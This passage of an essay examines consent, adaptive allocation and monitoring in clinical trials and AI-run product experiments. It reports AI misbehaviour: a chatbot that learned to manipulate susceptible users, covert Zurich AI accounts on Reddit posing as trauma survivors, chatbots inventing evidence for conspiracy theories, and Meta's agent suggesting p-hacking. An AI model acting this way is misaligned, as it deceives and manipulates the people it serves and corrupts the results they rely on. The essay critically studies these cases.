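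Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reached the opposite conclusion about companies in *Critical Condition* (2019). Their participants rated either changes to corporate policy or experiments that tested those changes. People found an experiment acceptable when all the policies it tested were acceptable, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. If one of the policies was unacceptable, they disliked the experiment too, but less than they disliked that policy.

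The same three researchers also showed how Meyer's method could produce an apparent objection to experiments when nobody had one. Suppose that people rate an experiment by whichever of its two versions they like less. Half of them give badges 5 points and posters 2, and the other half do the reverse:

| | Badges | Posters | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Second half | 2 | 5 | 2 |
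| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The experiment scores 1.5 points below both policies, although nobody rates it below their own less-liked policy. In general, the average of people's minimum ratings can't exceed the lower of the two averages,

E[min(*A*, *B*)] ≤ min(E[*A*], E[*B*]),

and it is strictly lower whenever people disagree about which policy is worse. When different people rate each option, as in the checklist scenario, this can't be ruled out.

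To rule it out, researchers have to ask the same person about all three options. Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues did this in 2020 and found that many people still rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Randi Vogt, Heck and colleagues did the same with 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (2024). Depending on the scenario, between 28% and 57% of participants rated the trial below both policies, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. Participants showed little or no overall aversion to trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because everyone could see that nobody yet knew the answer.

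Some people do object to experiments as such, but the arithmetic in the first studies probably exaggerated how strongly they object. The settings also differed. Mislavsky and colleagues asked about companies, where people may already expect less care for their interests, while most of the later evidence on aversion comes from medicine and public health.

None of this settles whether a company may test users without asking them. If the aversion is just a mistake about chance and ignorance, it gives users no claim to be asked, though a company that ignores it may lose their trust. If users are happy to be in a test, that shows little about whether they would accept versions they haven't seen. In the studies of aversion, the researchers wrote both options to look reasonable.

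### Versions that nobody would have launched

When an AI agent writes the versions, there may be nobody who has judged them fit for everyone. The 90 AgentX experiments that didn't qualify for full rollout don't prove this on their own, because a good idea can fail, and Meyer's argument requires only that someone could have defended launching it beforehand. But in A/B Agent, nobody was responsible for asking whether launching a version could be defended. Meyer's first two steps may still be true of a given strategy, but Kuaishou has no basis for asserting them.

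When a model learns by varying its own behaviour, the way it learns can undermine the defence that the company could have treated every user the same way. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to manipulate the few who would reward it and to behave well with the rest. Its makers could not have justified manipulating everyone, so it would make no sense to offer that defence to a targeted user.

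A long series of versions can also affect a user differently from any single version. In a simple A/B test, each person gets A or B and keeps it. A pupil whose tutor explains fractions in a new way every day may learn less than a pupil who stays with any one of those methods, and no school would choose constant change for its own sake. A user who meets many versions is also more likely to get a bad one. If 2% of an agent's versions are ones that no responsible person would give to everyone, a user who meets 50 versions has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one of the bad ones.

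The AI Act bans manipulative techniques, both during tests and after launch, but only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A chatbot that pleads with someone to stay another ten minutes probably doesn't meet that threshold.

A company could make Meyer's argument apply again by having someone with no stake in the result read each version first and decide whether they would defend giving it to everyone. This can be practical even with many experiments. AgentX put 100 experiments live in three weeks, or about five a day, so one person spending ten minutes on each could read a day's experiments in under an hour. Nobody could read all of Tab's suggestions in advance, so the reviewer would have to approve a range of behaviour instead, and the model would have to stay within it. For a tutor, the range might run from a one-line hint to a full worked solution but exclude praise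 for wrong answers. Meyer's argument would then cover any version within the range, as long as each is something a good teacher might do with the whole class.

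## Consent to an experiment that changes as it runs

Even if a reviewer decides that a range of tutoring methods is fit for the whole class, the pupils and their parents haven't agreed to an experiment. Informed consent in medicine requires that investigators disclose what matters about the study, and that people understand it, agree without pressure, and can leave later without losing anything they would otherwise have had. Someone who signs a form they don't understand, or who understands it but has no real way to refuse, hasn't given informed consent.

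Patients often misunderstand even simple trials. An adaptive trial is harder to explain, and some of the information investigators should give patients changes while the trial runs.

### What patients would have to understand

According to Sim, a patient joining a trial with adaptive allocation needs to grasp at least these points:

- A random draw decides the treatment, but the odds are uneven and will move as results come in.
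- A patient may still get the treatment that is currently behind.
- The results that move the odds are provisional, and the final verdict may go the other way.
- The odds for the first few patients rest on almost no data.

The information also goes out of date. Sim argues that results persuasive enough to change the odds are persuasive enough to share with new patients and with those already in the trial, who should then confirm that they still want to take part. But patients who learn that they are on the lagging treatment may drop out, and doctors who know the current odds can tell which treatment is ahead, which can bias how they judge their patients' progress.

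Sim concludes too quickly that patients should be told when the odds change. Thompson sampling changes the odds on evidence that few doctors would act on, and a patient who heard after eight results that A was ahead would probably make too much of it. Patients in fixed trials already agree not to see interim results, and patients in adaptive trials could do the same, as long as the consent form states plainly that the odds will change and that nobody will tell them how.

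A consent form that discloses the changing odds also gives patients a reason to wait. In the earlier example, the first person had a 50% chance of success and the ninth had 63%. A well-informed patient who could safely wait would let eight others go first, and if everybody did this, the trial would never start. Investigators can't solve this by withholding the changing odds, because then patients haven't consented to the trial they are in.

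Researchers know little about how patients understand this. Yada, Samawi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding how the informed consent process influences the decision to participate*, looked at 1,085 articles on consent to adaptive trials that run for years and test many treatments, and found four relevant studies. In two of them, patients helped to shape the consent form, and the two groups disagreed about whether it should explain adaptive allocation. Advisers to a stroke trial first thought that leaving out the details of randomisation would compromise patients' autonomy, but later chose to leave out adaptive allocation because it would take too long to explain and might oversell the trial. In the other study, patients and carers wanted the form to say that people who join later "have a better chance of getting a better treatment".

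That sentence is true on average but too confident. Early results sometimes push the odds towards the worse treatment, so "probably" belongs in it.

### The therapeutic misconception

About forty years ago, researchers interviewed patients in a randomised trial of a psychiatric drug. The patients could describe randomisation in theory. But one of them, when asked how their treatment would be chosen, said "I hope it isn't by chance" and expected everyone to get the medication they needed. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023), in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*, use this story to introduce the *therapeutic misconception*, the belief that someone chose your treatment in a trial for your own good. People with a related misunderstanding, *therapeutic misestimation*, may know they are in a study but expect too much benefit or too little risk.

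Meurer, Lewis and Berry (2012), in *Adaptive Clinical Trials*, suggested that adaptive trials could partly remedy the misconception. Many patients think that a trial is meant to improve their outcomes, but most trials aren't designed to do this even for their participants as a group. Adaptive trials are, at least for people who join late, so they can "close the gap between what trial participants believe and what they experience". On this view, investigators who can't correct patients' false belief should run trials that match it more closely.

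Sim answers that the misconception is about individual care, while adaptive allocation responds only to average results. Adaptive allocation may even make the misconception worse, because "the computer favours the treatment that is working" sounds like a doctor's decision. Patients on the lagging treatment would be the most mistaken about why they got it, and those on the leading one might take their assignment as proof that it works.

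Some trials come closer to what patients imagine. BATTLE, a lung cancer trial that Heynemann and colleagues describe, sorted patients into five groups by the biology of their tumours and used each group's results to set that group's odds of receiving each treatment. A patient's own disease therefore affected which treatment they were likely to get, but only through a feature shared with many others. Heynemann and colleagues add that hoping to benefit from a trial is less often a mistake than it used to be. In early-phase cancer trials run through one American programme, 4.2% of patients responded to treatment between 1974 and 1982, compared with 12.2% between 2000 and 2019. That increase reflects better drugs, so it doesn't show whether adaptive allocation misleads people.

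The most direct evidence comes from one of the four studies that Yada and colleagues found, an experiment by Tehranisa and Meurer. They asked 418 adults in an emergency department, none of whom was having a stroke, whether they would join an imaginary stroke trial. About 67% agreed when the trial was adaptive and 55% when it was not. The two groups rated their own understanding about equally, but significantly fewer people in the adaptive group could say correctly how the trial would assign patients.

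Both sides can use this result. The form stated that the adaptive group's odds of getting the better-performing treatment could be as high as 80:20, which is a good reason to consent. But some people may have agreed because they thought someone would pick the right treatment for them, and the experiment can't show who agreed for which reason. It does show that asking people whether they understood is a poor way to check.

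Meurer and colleagues are right that an adaptive trial is designed to do more to help the people in it, and Sim is right that patients can easily mistake this for personal care. A consent form could address this mistake in one sentence, by saying that a computer will draw the treatment by lot and that nobody will choose it for the patient. Patients may not like that sentence, since Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Trial participants' self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, found low acceptance of some descriptions of randomisation, especially those that mention gambling or luck.

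### When less than full consent is enough

An American ethics board can waive full consent to a study under certain conditions. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) lists four from the 2009 version of the federal rules: the study must carry no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, the study must be impracticable without the waiver, and investigators must tell participants more afterwards where appropriate. A British stroke trial, *Specialist PrE-hospital rEDirection for ischaemic stroke thrombectomY (SPEEDY)*, obtained a waiver on similar grounds. The trial changes which hospital some patients go to first, so that they can reach a recommended treatment sooner. Doctors still decide who gets that treatment, and the investigators judged the added risk negligible.

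A smaller departure is to notify everyone and let them opt out. *Patients' beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* describes a survey about an imaginary hospital that uses letters, brochures and posters to tell patients that it does research alongside care. One of the hospital's trials compared taking the same blood pressure drug in the morning and at night. Notice seems adequate for a trial like that, provided patients see it and can opt out.

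Broad consent means agreeing once to a class of later studies. American rules allow it for storing people's data and tissue and reusing them in research that does nothing further to the person who gave them.

In emergencies, doctors can give a short explanation first and the full one later. *Brief Consent Methods Enable Rapid Enrollment in Acute Stroke Trial* recommends this two-stage process for treatments that must start quickly, and it seemed acceptable to people in the trial. The kind of consent people prefer can depend on the setting. *A rapid review of community engagement and informed consent processes* cites a survey about research in an imaginary flu pandemic. For studies at a family doctor's surgery, 58% of people preferred written consent beforehand and 34% would accept something simpler. For intensive care, the most popular choice, at 41%, was to ask for consent later.

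Psychologists sometimes can't explain a study in advance without spoiling it, so they debrief participants afterwards. A good debriefing corrects any false belief the study created and lets participants withdraw their data.

Agreeing once to "research" or "improving our services" is a poor match for the broad consent people give to the reuse of their stored tissue, though companies that rely on their terms of service are claiming something like it. Reusing tissue does nothing more to the donor, but a product experiment changes what the user gets. Hardly anyone reads the terms, users who refuse them can't use the product, and users generally can't leave one experiment without leaving the service. The terms don't work as notice with an opt-out either, because they don't say which experiments are running or let users opt out of them.

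Most A/B tests have a better claim to a waiver. Moving a search bar carries minimal risk, and a consent form would annoy shoppers more than the change would. But an ethics board reviews a study before waiving consent, whereas a company that relies on its terms of service makes that decision for itself. The company also usually tells users nothing afterwards. Straub, in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, reports that nearly 40% of users value transparency above anything else about social media experiments, including their purpose and effects. A company could publish a list of its finished experiments at little cost.

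### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook relied on this sort of agreement when Adam Kramer and colleagues tested whether people catch moods from their friends' posts. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a list of positive or negative words. Each time the feed loaded for users in one group, Facebook left out each positive post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For another group, it did the same with negative posts. Each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

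People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest of these effects was about 0.02 standard deviations, too small for anyone to notice in a single person. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that tiny effects add up at Facebook's scale, but this applies to harm as well.

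A tiny average effect can also hide larger effects on a few people. The analysis covered about 155,000 users who saw fewer positive posts. If one in twenty of them was depressed, Facebook made the feeds of nearly 8,000 depressed people gloomier without checking on them. There is no evidence that any of them were harmed, but the study only counted words, so it could hardly have detected harm.

The article said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy. Reporters then found that the policy hadn't mentioned research until May 2012, four months after the experiment. In July 2014 the journal published an editorial expression of concern, saying the study may not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal did not retract the article. That October, Facebook announced closer internal review of sensitive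 research but did not promise to ask users for their consent.

An ethics board might well have waived advance consent, since people who knew about the experiment might have written differently. Facebook's failure to tell users afterwards is much harder to excuse. The company could have messaged every user involved as soon as the week was over, but the public learned of the experiment more than two years later, from the article and the news coverage.

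### The covert accounts on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich joined these arguments with AI accounts that posed as people, although the forum banned undisclosed AI. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive that the moderators later released, which contains 1,532 comments by 33 accounts on 1,515 threads. (Sen and colleagues give about 1,700 comments on 404 threads in one month, but Jaidka and Ahmed worked from the comments themselves.)

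The system drafted sixteen replies to each post. An AI judge ranked them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their old posts. Others came from a model trained on earlier comments that had changed minds in the forum. The researchers told the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

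Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the tactics in each comment:

| Tactic | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreeing with the user or correcting them | 93.3% |
| Citing an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Appealing to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referring to an identity, such as age, religion or politics | 46.1% |
| Claiming an identity for the account itself | 42.9% |

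Some of these labels were applied loosely. One comment counted as targeting identity because it mentioned teenagers, and another because it mentioned American tourists, so the 46.1% doesn't measure how often the accounts used what they had guessed about someone. The last row is more troubling, because any human identity the accounts claimed was false. According to Sen and colleagues, they posed as rape survivors and therapists, among others.

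The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users objected to the lack of consent, the false identities, the profiling and the breach of the forum's rules. Some also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts they were persuading belonged to people, a fair scientific objection. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the researchers' accounts, their draft paper is no longer publicly available, and the study's leader received a formal warning.

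The best argument for secrecy is that people may argue differently when they know their opponent is a machine, so an open experiment can't show what hidden bots would achieve. This matters because others could run such bots without publishing anything. But the researchers could have asked the moderators first, and announced a period in which some commenters would be AIs and users could opt out. The results would have been weaker because everyone would have been more suspicious, but they would still have been worth having. The invented trauma is even harder to defend, because researchers can test how persuasive an AI's arguments are without having it claim to be a rape survivor.

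### Agreeing to argue with a misleading AI

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied a form of persuasion at least as alarming, but with people who had agreed to take part. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot, typically for five to ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they let it invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent statement warned them that information in the study might not be accurate.

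In the first experiment, people whose chatbot argued for the theory came to believe it 13.6 points more strongly on a 100-point scale. In the debriefing, they first read that the AI might have used false information and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked to a second AI, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. Afterwards their belief was 5.8 points lower than at the start. In the second experiment, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the debriefing.

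Participants did not give full consent, because they were warned that the chatbot might be inaccurate but not that it might have been instructed to lie to them. The debriefing made up for much of this, but perhaps not all. The researchers measured its effect immediately, so the effect may have faded later. Participants who heard the case for one theory also became more inclined to believe others, which the debriefing didn't set out to correct. Anyone who closed the window halfway through would presumably have missed the debriefing.

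This study still treated people much better than the Zurich experiment did, and it produced clearer evidence about what changed their minds. It also shows that a warning does little by itself. The participants knew they were talking to an AI that might be wrong, and many believed it anyway. A company therefore doesn't protect users from an experiment in persuasion by labeling its chatbot and adding a line about possible mistakes.

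### What is different about an AI system

A consent form normally names the treatments, so investigators have to keep rewriting it in a trial that adds drugs as it runs. In *Considerations raised during the regulatory and ethics review of platform clinical trials*, de Jong, van Hout and colleagues (2026) examined 1,218 comments that European reviewers made on five such trials. Reviewers reminded investigators that adding or removing a treatment means writing a new form and getting it approved. In one case they asked how the investigators would choose future drugs that had not yet been identified. Under American draft guidance, as Yada and colleagues summarise it, consent should cover every treatment a participant might be assigned.

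Neither approach works for an agent that writes its own treatments. At AgentX's pace, the company would need about 33 new consent forms a week. Nobody would read them, and the company couldn't write them all in advance, because the agent designs later experiments only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

Personalised systems also change the therapeutic misconception. In a trial, a doctor can correct it by explaining that a computer assigned the treatment at random. But a personalised tutor does use data about a pupil to choose the next exercise. A pupil who thinks "it picked this for me" is right, but may be wrong about the purpose if the tutor picked the exercise to keep the pupil in the app or to find out how such pupils respond. Because the belief is partly true, a simple explanation like the doctor's can't correct it. A trial also ends, and its patients return to ordinary care,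 whereas a tutor can keep experimenting for as long as the pupil uses it, so the pupil may never discover the mistake.

Experiments can also affect people who never signed up. Sen and colleagues draw a useful comparison with challenge studies, where researchers who deliberately infect healthy volunteers must keep the infection from spreading and tell the volunteers about the risk to others. Facebook's experiment affected the friends whose posts it hid, and the Zurich comments reached everyone who read the threads. If an AI coding tool tries a riskier style of editing, the people who later use the edited program bear part of the risk. When Costello and colleagues studied whether people would spread conspiracy theories, they avoided this problem by asking for imaginary social media posts instead of real ones.

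When researchers can't contain an experiment's effects, they can at least ask the community. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest consulting online communities before experimenting in them, and Straub proposes citizens' juries and advisory boards. A jury can't consent on anyone's behalf, and its members may favor research more than the people they represent. But the Zurich researchers could easily have found out what r/changemyview wanted, because it had moderators and a written rule against undisclosed AI.

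### Consent to a range of treatments

People do sometimes agree to things that nobody can describe exactly. A patient lets a surgeon decide during the operation how much tissue to remove, within limits they have discussed. Users could agree to an experimenting AI system in a similar way, by accepting a range of behaviour. For an adult using a language tutor, the request might read:

> The tutor will try different ways of teaching you, from short hints to full explanations. Sometimes it will choose one to find out how well that method works. Its goal is to improve your score on a test next month. It will not praise wrong answers, pretend to be a person or try to keep you here after the lesson. You can switch off the experiments and still use the tutor.

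This wording is short enough to read, and it covers methods that the tutor hasn't developed yet. It addresses the misconception by stating that the tutor makes some choices to learn about the method. It also states the goal, so users can judge whether it matches their own. The last sentence matters most for voluntariness, because users who have to give up the tutor to escape the experiments are under pressure to accept them.

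Users could also choose which kinds of experiments to allow. Reviewers of the trials that de Jong and colleagues studied asked whether patients could pick which groups of treatments to join. An app could likewise let someone accept tests of teaching methods but refuse tests of prices. If the company later wanted to go outside the range, it would have to ask again.

For this to count as consent, people have to find even the worst method in the range acceptable, not just the average one, because the system may settle on the worst if it scores well. A range such as "ways of improving your experience" fails because it rules out almost nothing. The range also has to limit how often the methods change.

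Even a range with clear limits may allow more than it seems to. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims supporting conspiracy theories that were false fell from 23% to 6%, and it sometimes argued against the theory. But it still raised belief by 4.6 points on average, compared with about 12 points without the rule, partly by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. A participant who had agreed to hear "only accurate information" would probably not have expected this. The company would have to test the range on well-informed volunteers first, and then tell everyone else how the most harmful versions in the range had affected those volunteers.

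## Fixed plans, independent monitoring and stopping

People who agree to a range of experiments have to trust the company to stay within that range and to stop if an experiment is hurting them. Patients in an adaptive trial need similar trust, because the trial will change after they sign the consent form. Investigators earn that trust mainly by writing down the possible changes before anyone enrols and by letting only independent people see the early results.

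### What the plan contains

Drug regulators set out what they expect in E20, the draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The American edition is FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). It deals mainly with confirmatory trials, which sponsors run to settle whether a treatment works. (The sponsor is usually the company that makes the drug.) Before such a trial starts, the sponsor has to specify:

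- how often statisticians will analyse the interim data, and when;
- what may change as a result, and by what rule;
- the statistical methods for the interim and final analyses;
- how it will keep the interim results confidential.

The sponsor also has to justify using an adaptive design by comparing it with simpler ones. This often requires simulating the trial many times with imaginary patients, including runs in which the treatment does nothing, and counting how often the trial would wrongly declare the treatment effective.

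The regulators are wary of response-adaptive randomisation but don't rule it out. Their biggest worry is that outcomes may drift over time. They suggest changing the assignment odds at only one or a few interim analyses, so that statisticians can analyse each stage separately and then combine the results. They discourage the original play-the-winner rule because it involves no randomness, so staff can predict the next patient's treatment.

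### How repeated looks produce false positives

Suppose that a treatment does nothing, and that the investigators will call it effective or harmful if the difference between the arms has a p-value below 0.05. If they test once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of being wrong. If they also test halfway through and stop if the result is significant, the chance rises to 8.3%. The halfway test contributes 5%, and the other 3.3% comes from trials that look unremarkable halfway but cross the line at the end. More looks make the problem worse:

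| Equally spaced looks | False positives if the threshold is always 0.05 | Constant threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.029 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.016 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.011 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

Someone who kept checking forever would eventually get a significant result from a useless treatment.

Group sequential designs fix this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed the constant thresholds in the last column in 1977. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that is very strict early on and relaxes later. With five looks, its thresholds are about 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0084, 0.023 and 0.041. For 80% power, Pocock's rule needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a trial with one look, while O'Brien and Fleming's needs only about 3% more. Pocock's rule stops sooner when a treatment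 is much better, so fewer patients receive the inferior one.

Stopping early also exaggerates the benefit, because a trial stops when its results happen to be extreme. In a trial with five planned analyses under Pocock's rule, the first uses only a fifth of the data, so only a very large difference can cross the threshold. A trial that stopped there would show a difference at least 70% larger than the one it was designed to detect. It would also have followed few patients for a short time, and might have missed a rare side effect. For these reasons the regulators expect highly persuasive results before a trial stops for success, and say that rules for stopping early for success are more common when the outcome is survival.

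Stopping a trial because the treatment looks hopeless carries less statistical risk, since nobody will declare the treatment effective. The regulators recommend making such rules *nonbinding*, so that a committee can continue the trial if, for example, the safety results look unusually good.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Group sequential rules suit a committee that meets five times, but they are awkward for a software company whose engineers can check a dashboard whenever they like. *Always-valid* methods, which Ramesh Johari and colleagues developed for A/B tests, remain correct however often the engineers check the results.

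An imaginary bet shows how they work. Pair up users, one on version A and one on version B, and record which of the two had the better result, ignoring ties. Start with 1 unit of money. Multiply it by 1.2 whenever A wins and by 0.8 whenever B wins. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win, so the expected amount of money never changes:

(1.2 + 0.8)/2 = 1.

The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in a fair game like this, where the money can't go below zero,

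P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The engineers can therefore check after every pair and declare A better as soon as the money reaches 20.

If A really wins 60% of the time, the betting test takes about 150 pairs on average, roughly the same number as a conventional one-directional test with 80% power. But its length varies a lot, and about one in ten such tests would take more than 300 pairs. If A wins only 55% of the time, the money hardly grows, because this bet stakes too much on each pair. Statisticians usually spread the money over many sizes of bet, which makes the test more reliable for small differences but slower for any one difference than a bet sized for it.

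### Who sees the results

People may change their behaviour when they learn how a trial is going, even if its stopping rule is correct. An investigator who hears that a drug has shown little benefit so far may take this as proof that it doesn't work and enrol fewer patients. The regulators therefore recommend that participants, investigators and the sponsor don't see interim results broken down by treatment.

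Two independent groups see the interim results instead, the statisticians who prepare the reports and the data monitoring committee. The committee usually protects patients' safety and, in an adaptive trial, may also carry out the planned changes. It should include at least one statistician experienced in this kind of design, and its members shouldn't have a conflict of interest or another role in the trial. The committee can't stop the trial by itself. It sends its recommendation to designated people at the sponsor, normally without the results behind it. If it recommends stopping, those people may see the main results before they decide.

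A change to a trial can reveal the interim result that prompted it. If a rule requires enrolling more patients when the interim benefit is smaller, anyone who knows the rule and the new enrollment target can work out the benefit. FDA's guidance suggests allowing only a few possible trial sizes, keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document, or telling hospitals only that the trial hasn't yet reached its target.

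### Planned rules against the committee's judgement

The 2026 exchange in *Clinical Trials* that reopened the argument about equipoise also included a dispute over how much of a trial to fix in advance. Baas and colleagues write that the statistician Colin Begg thought they wanted a design "set in stone", and that he defended the "enlightened judgment" of monitoring committees. Another statistician, Janet Wittes, pointed to the burden that complicated designs place on those committees.

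Baas and colleagues reply that committees will always be needed for events nobody foresaw, such as a safety problem discovered elsewhere. But when investigators know they are unsure about something, such as how much patients' outcomes will vary, they should write a rule for it instead of hoping a committee will fix the problem later. The committee then has to understand the rule and check that the trial follows it, without reopening the debate over its merits mid-trial. If members override the rule without a clear safety reason, they may raise the false-positive rate and leave regulators unable to interpret the results.

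Begg also argued that group sequential designs are so common that a "fixed" trial is a straw man. The figures in the rejoinder don't support this. One review found 74 such designs among 54,752 registered trials, and another found that 576 of 1,772 trials published in leading journals before 2005 used a monitoring committee or interim analyses. Both reviews are old, and the first probably missed designs that the registry entries didn't describe, but they suggest that many trials had no formal review of the data before they ended.

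The two sides are closer than they sound, because statisticians can build room for judgement into the analysis. Suppose that a trial has two stages and the committee may change the size of the second. Let *Z*<sub>1</sub> be the standardised difference between the arms among first-stage patients, and *Z*<sub>2</sub> the same for second-stage patients only. The plan fixes the final test statistic as

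*Z* = (*Z*<sub>1</sub> + *Z*<sub>2</sub>)/√2.

If the treatment does nothing, *Z*<sub>2</sub> follows the same bell curve whatever size the committee chose, and therefore so does *Z*. The committee can depart from the expected rule without raising the false-positive rate, but the result loses some precision. If the second stage ends up three times as large as the first, each of its patients gets less weight than a patient in the first.

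The FDA's text generally recommends methods with this kind of flexibility, and gives the example of a trial designed to choose between two doses based on how well they work. If they work about equally well but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem, the committee should be able to choose the lower one. Without a suitable method, adjusting a trial's size after seeing the estimated benefit can more than double the false-positive rate. So Baas and colleagues are right that improvising is dangerous, but the danger depends on the planned analysis as well as on the committee.

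### Where the E20 guideline stands

The ICH endorsed its draft guideline on adaptive trials for consultation on 25 June 2025. *ICH E20 Draft Guideline on Adaptive Design for Clinical Trials* gives 30 November 2025 as the EU's deadline for comments. The EU's medicines regulator, the EMA, collected requests to pass on to the group drafting the guideline. These were for more examples and for explicit recognition of trials that test many treatments under one plan.

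Industry welcomed the prospect of a common standard but disliked some of the demands. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, quotes the objection that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to conventional trials. The objection is fair, and Baas and colleagues want every trial to justify its choice to adapt or not.

E20 is probably still a draft. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists one final guideline adopted at the June 2026 meeting, an annex on good clinical practice. E20 was not adopted there. After the November meeting, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported the adoption of a guideline on how long drugs keep. Companies can already use the E20 draft to see what regulators are likely to ask.

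### Meta's assistant for A/B tests

Software companies have no equivalent of E20, but some have built their own controls. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ABTest Agent, a language model that helps staff retrieve, check and diagnose experiment results. Unlike Kuaishou's A/B Agent, it doesn't design the variants, and people still decide what to launch.

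Language models sometimes produce false numbers, so the engineers let the model choose which procedures to run and in what order, while fixed code does all the calculations. If someone requests a report every morning on an experiment's progress, the model first looks up which days have data, then retrieves the results for those days. The tools reject any date outside the experiment. The model must also check the data for problems. If it leaves out a section of the report, or includes a table that doesn't come from one of the analysis tools, the software won't issue the report until the model fixes it.

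Daley and colleagues found that restricting the model often helped. At first it could write its own code to fetch results, which made it slower and caused more errors. It also gave better answers when they limited its reference material to documents that experts had checked. When they let it answer questions on a forum, where no template constrained it, its answers became less accurate. It can still investigate freely when something looks wrong. It once found in ten minutes that a measure was being counted twice on certain days, a problem that would otherwise have remained unresolved for a day.

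Correct arithmetic doesn't prevent *p-hacking*, trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. In several sessions, the agent recommended this to experimenters who wanted good news, for example by suggesting that they remove unfavourable days. Some experimenters asked for it directly. One asked whether the treatment effect was significant in any seven-day period. Another said the result would be significant without a certain date and asked the agent to find valid reasons to exclude it.

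The agent's conclusion could be wrong even if every number it returned was correct. If a four-week experiment has no effect, testing each week separately at the 5% level gives a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of at least one significant result. The agent can check all 22 overlapping seven-day periods in seconds, which raises the chance further. The hours each extra comparison took used to limit how many an analyst could make, but that limit is almost gone.

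Meta now audits completed sessions to check whether anyone searched across measures or time periods, chose exclusions after seeing the data, or extended an experiment after looking at the results. Staff may search freely when debugging, but Daley and colleagues say a launch decision should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the experiment began.

The audit is sensible, but it comes after the experimenter has seen the tempting result. In a drug trial, the people hoping for success wouldn't have seen it. Meta could get closer to this by having fixed code run the launch analysis once, on the date in the plan, and by labelling every other analysis as exploratory. Its engineers have found that the agent is more reliable when software enforces a rule.

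### A plan for versions that don't exist yet

The ABTest Agent works on experiments that people designed, but an agent that invents new arms has no fixed plan in the sense drug regulators use. If a sponsor wants to choose between treatments partway through a trial, FDA's text requires it to name the candidates beforehand. Kuaishou couldn't have named the candidates beforehand for A/B Agent. But a company could still fix the range of arms, the measures, the number of people exposed and the conditions for stopping.

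The range works best if software can enforce it. A company could easily program a limit on how many notifications a shopping app sends, but a rule against manipulative messages needs an independent reviewer named in the plan.

Fixing the measures means fixing the final analysis as well as the list of things to count. This matters more when an agent tries many variants. If it tests 100 useless ones at the usual 5% threshold, it will find two or three apparent improvements on average. A plan can control this even though nobody knows what the variants will be. For instance, it could give the *i*th variant the threshold

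α<sub>i</sub> = 0.05 × 6/(π²*i*²).

These thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, however many variants the agent writes, so the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%. But the threshold falls from 0.03 for the first variant to 0.0003 for the tenth, which would make later discoveries very slow. It would usually be more practical to let the agent search freely, then freeze its best variant and test it once more on new users. Only the final test would count as evidence for a launch.

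Restricting how many people receive a new variant limits the damage it can do before anyone knows whether it is harmful. Suppose that each new variant goes to 1,000 people before anyone else. If a variant seriously harms 0.3% of users, there is a 95% chance that it will seriously harm at least one of the 1,000. Finding no serious harm among them would be fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.3%, provided that the company has some way of noticing harm beyond sales figures and watch time. The plan should also limit how many new variants any one person is given.

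Stopping rules for harm should require less evidence than rules for success. A rule that required conclusive evidence of harm would not have stopped any of A/B Agent's short tests. A company could instead pause a test whenever a measure of harm is more likely than not to have worsened by some stated amount, accepting that many pauses will be false alarms. False alarms do little harm on a shopping feed, but this would be a poor rule for a crisis line, where switching off a helpful version could hurt people.

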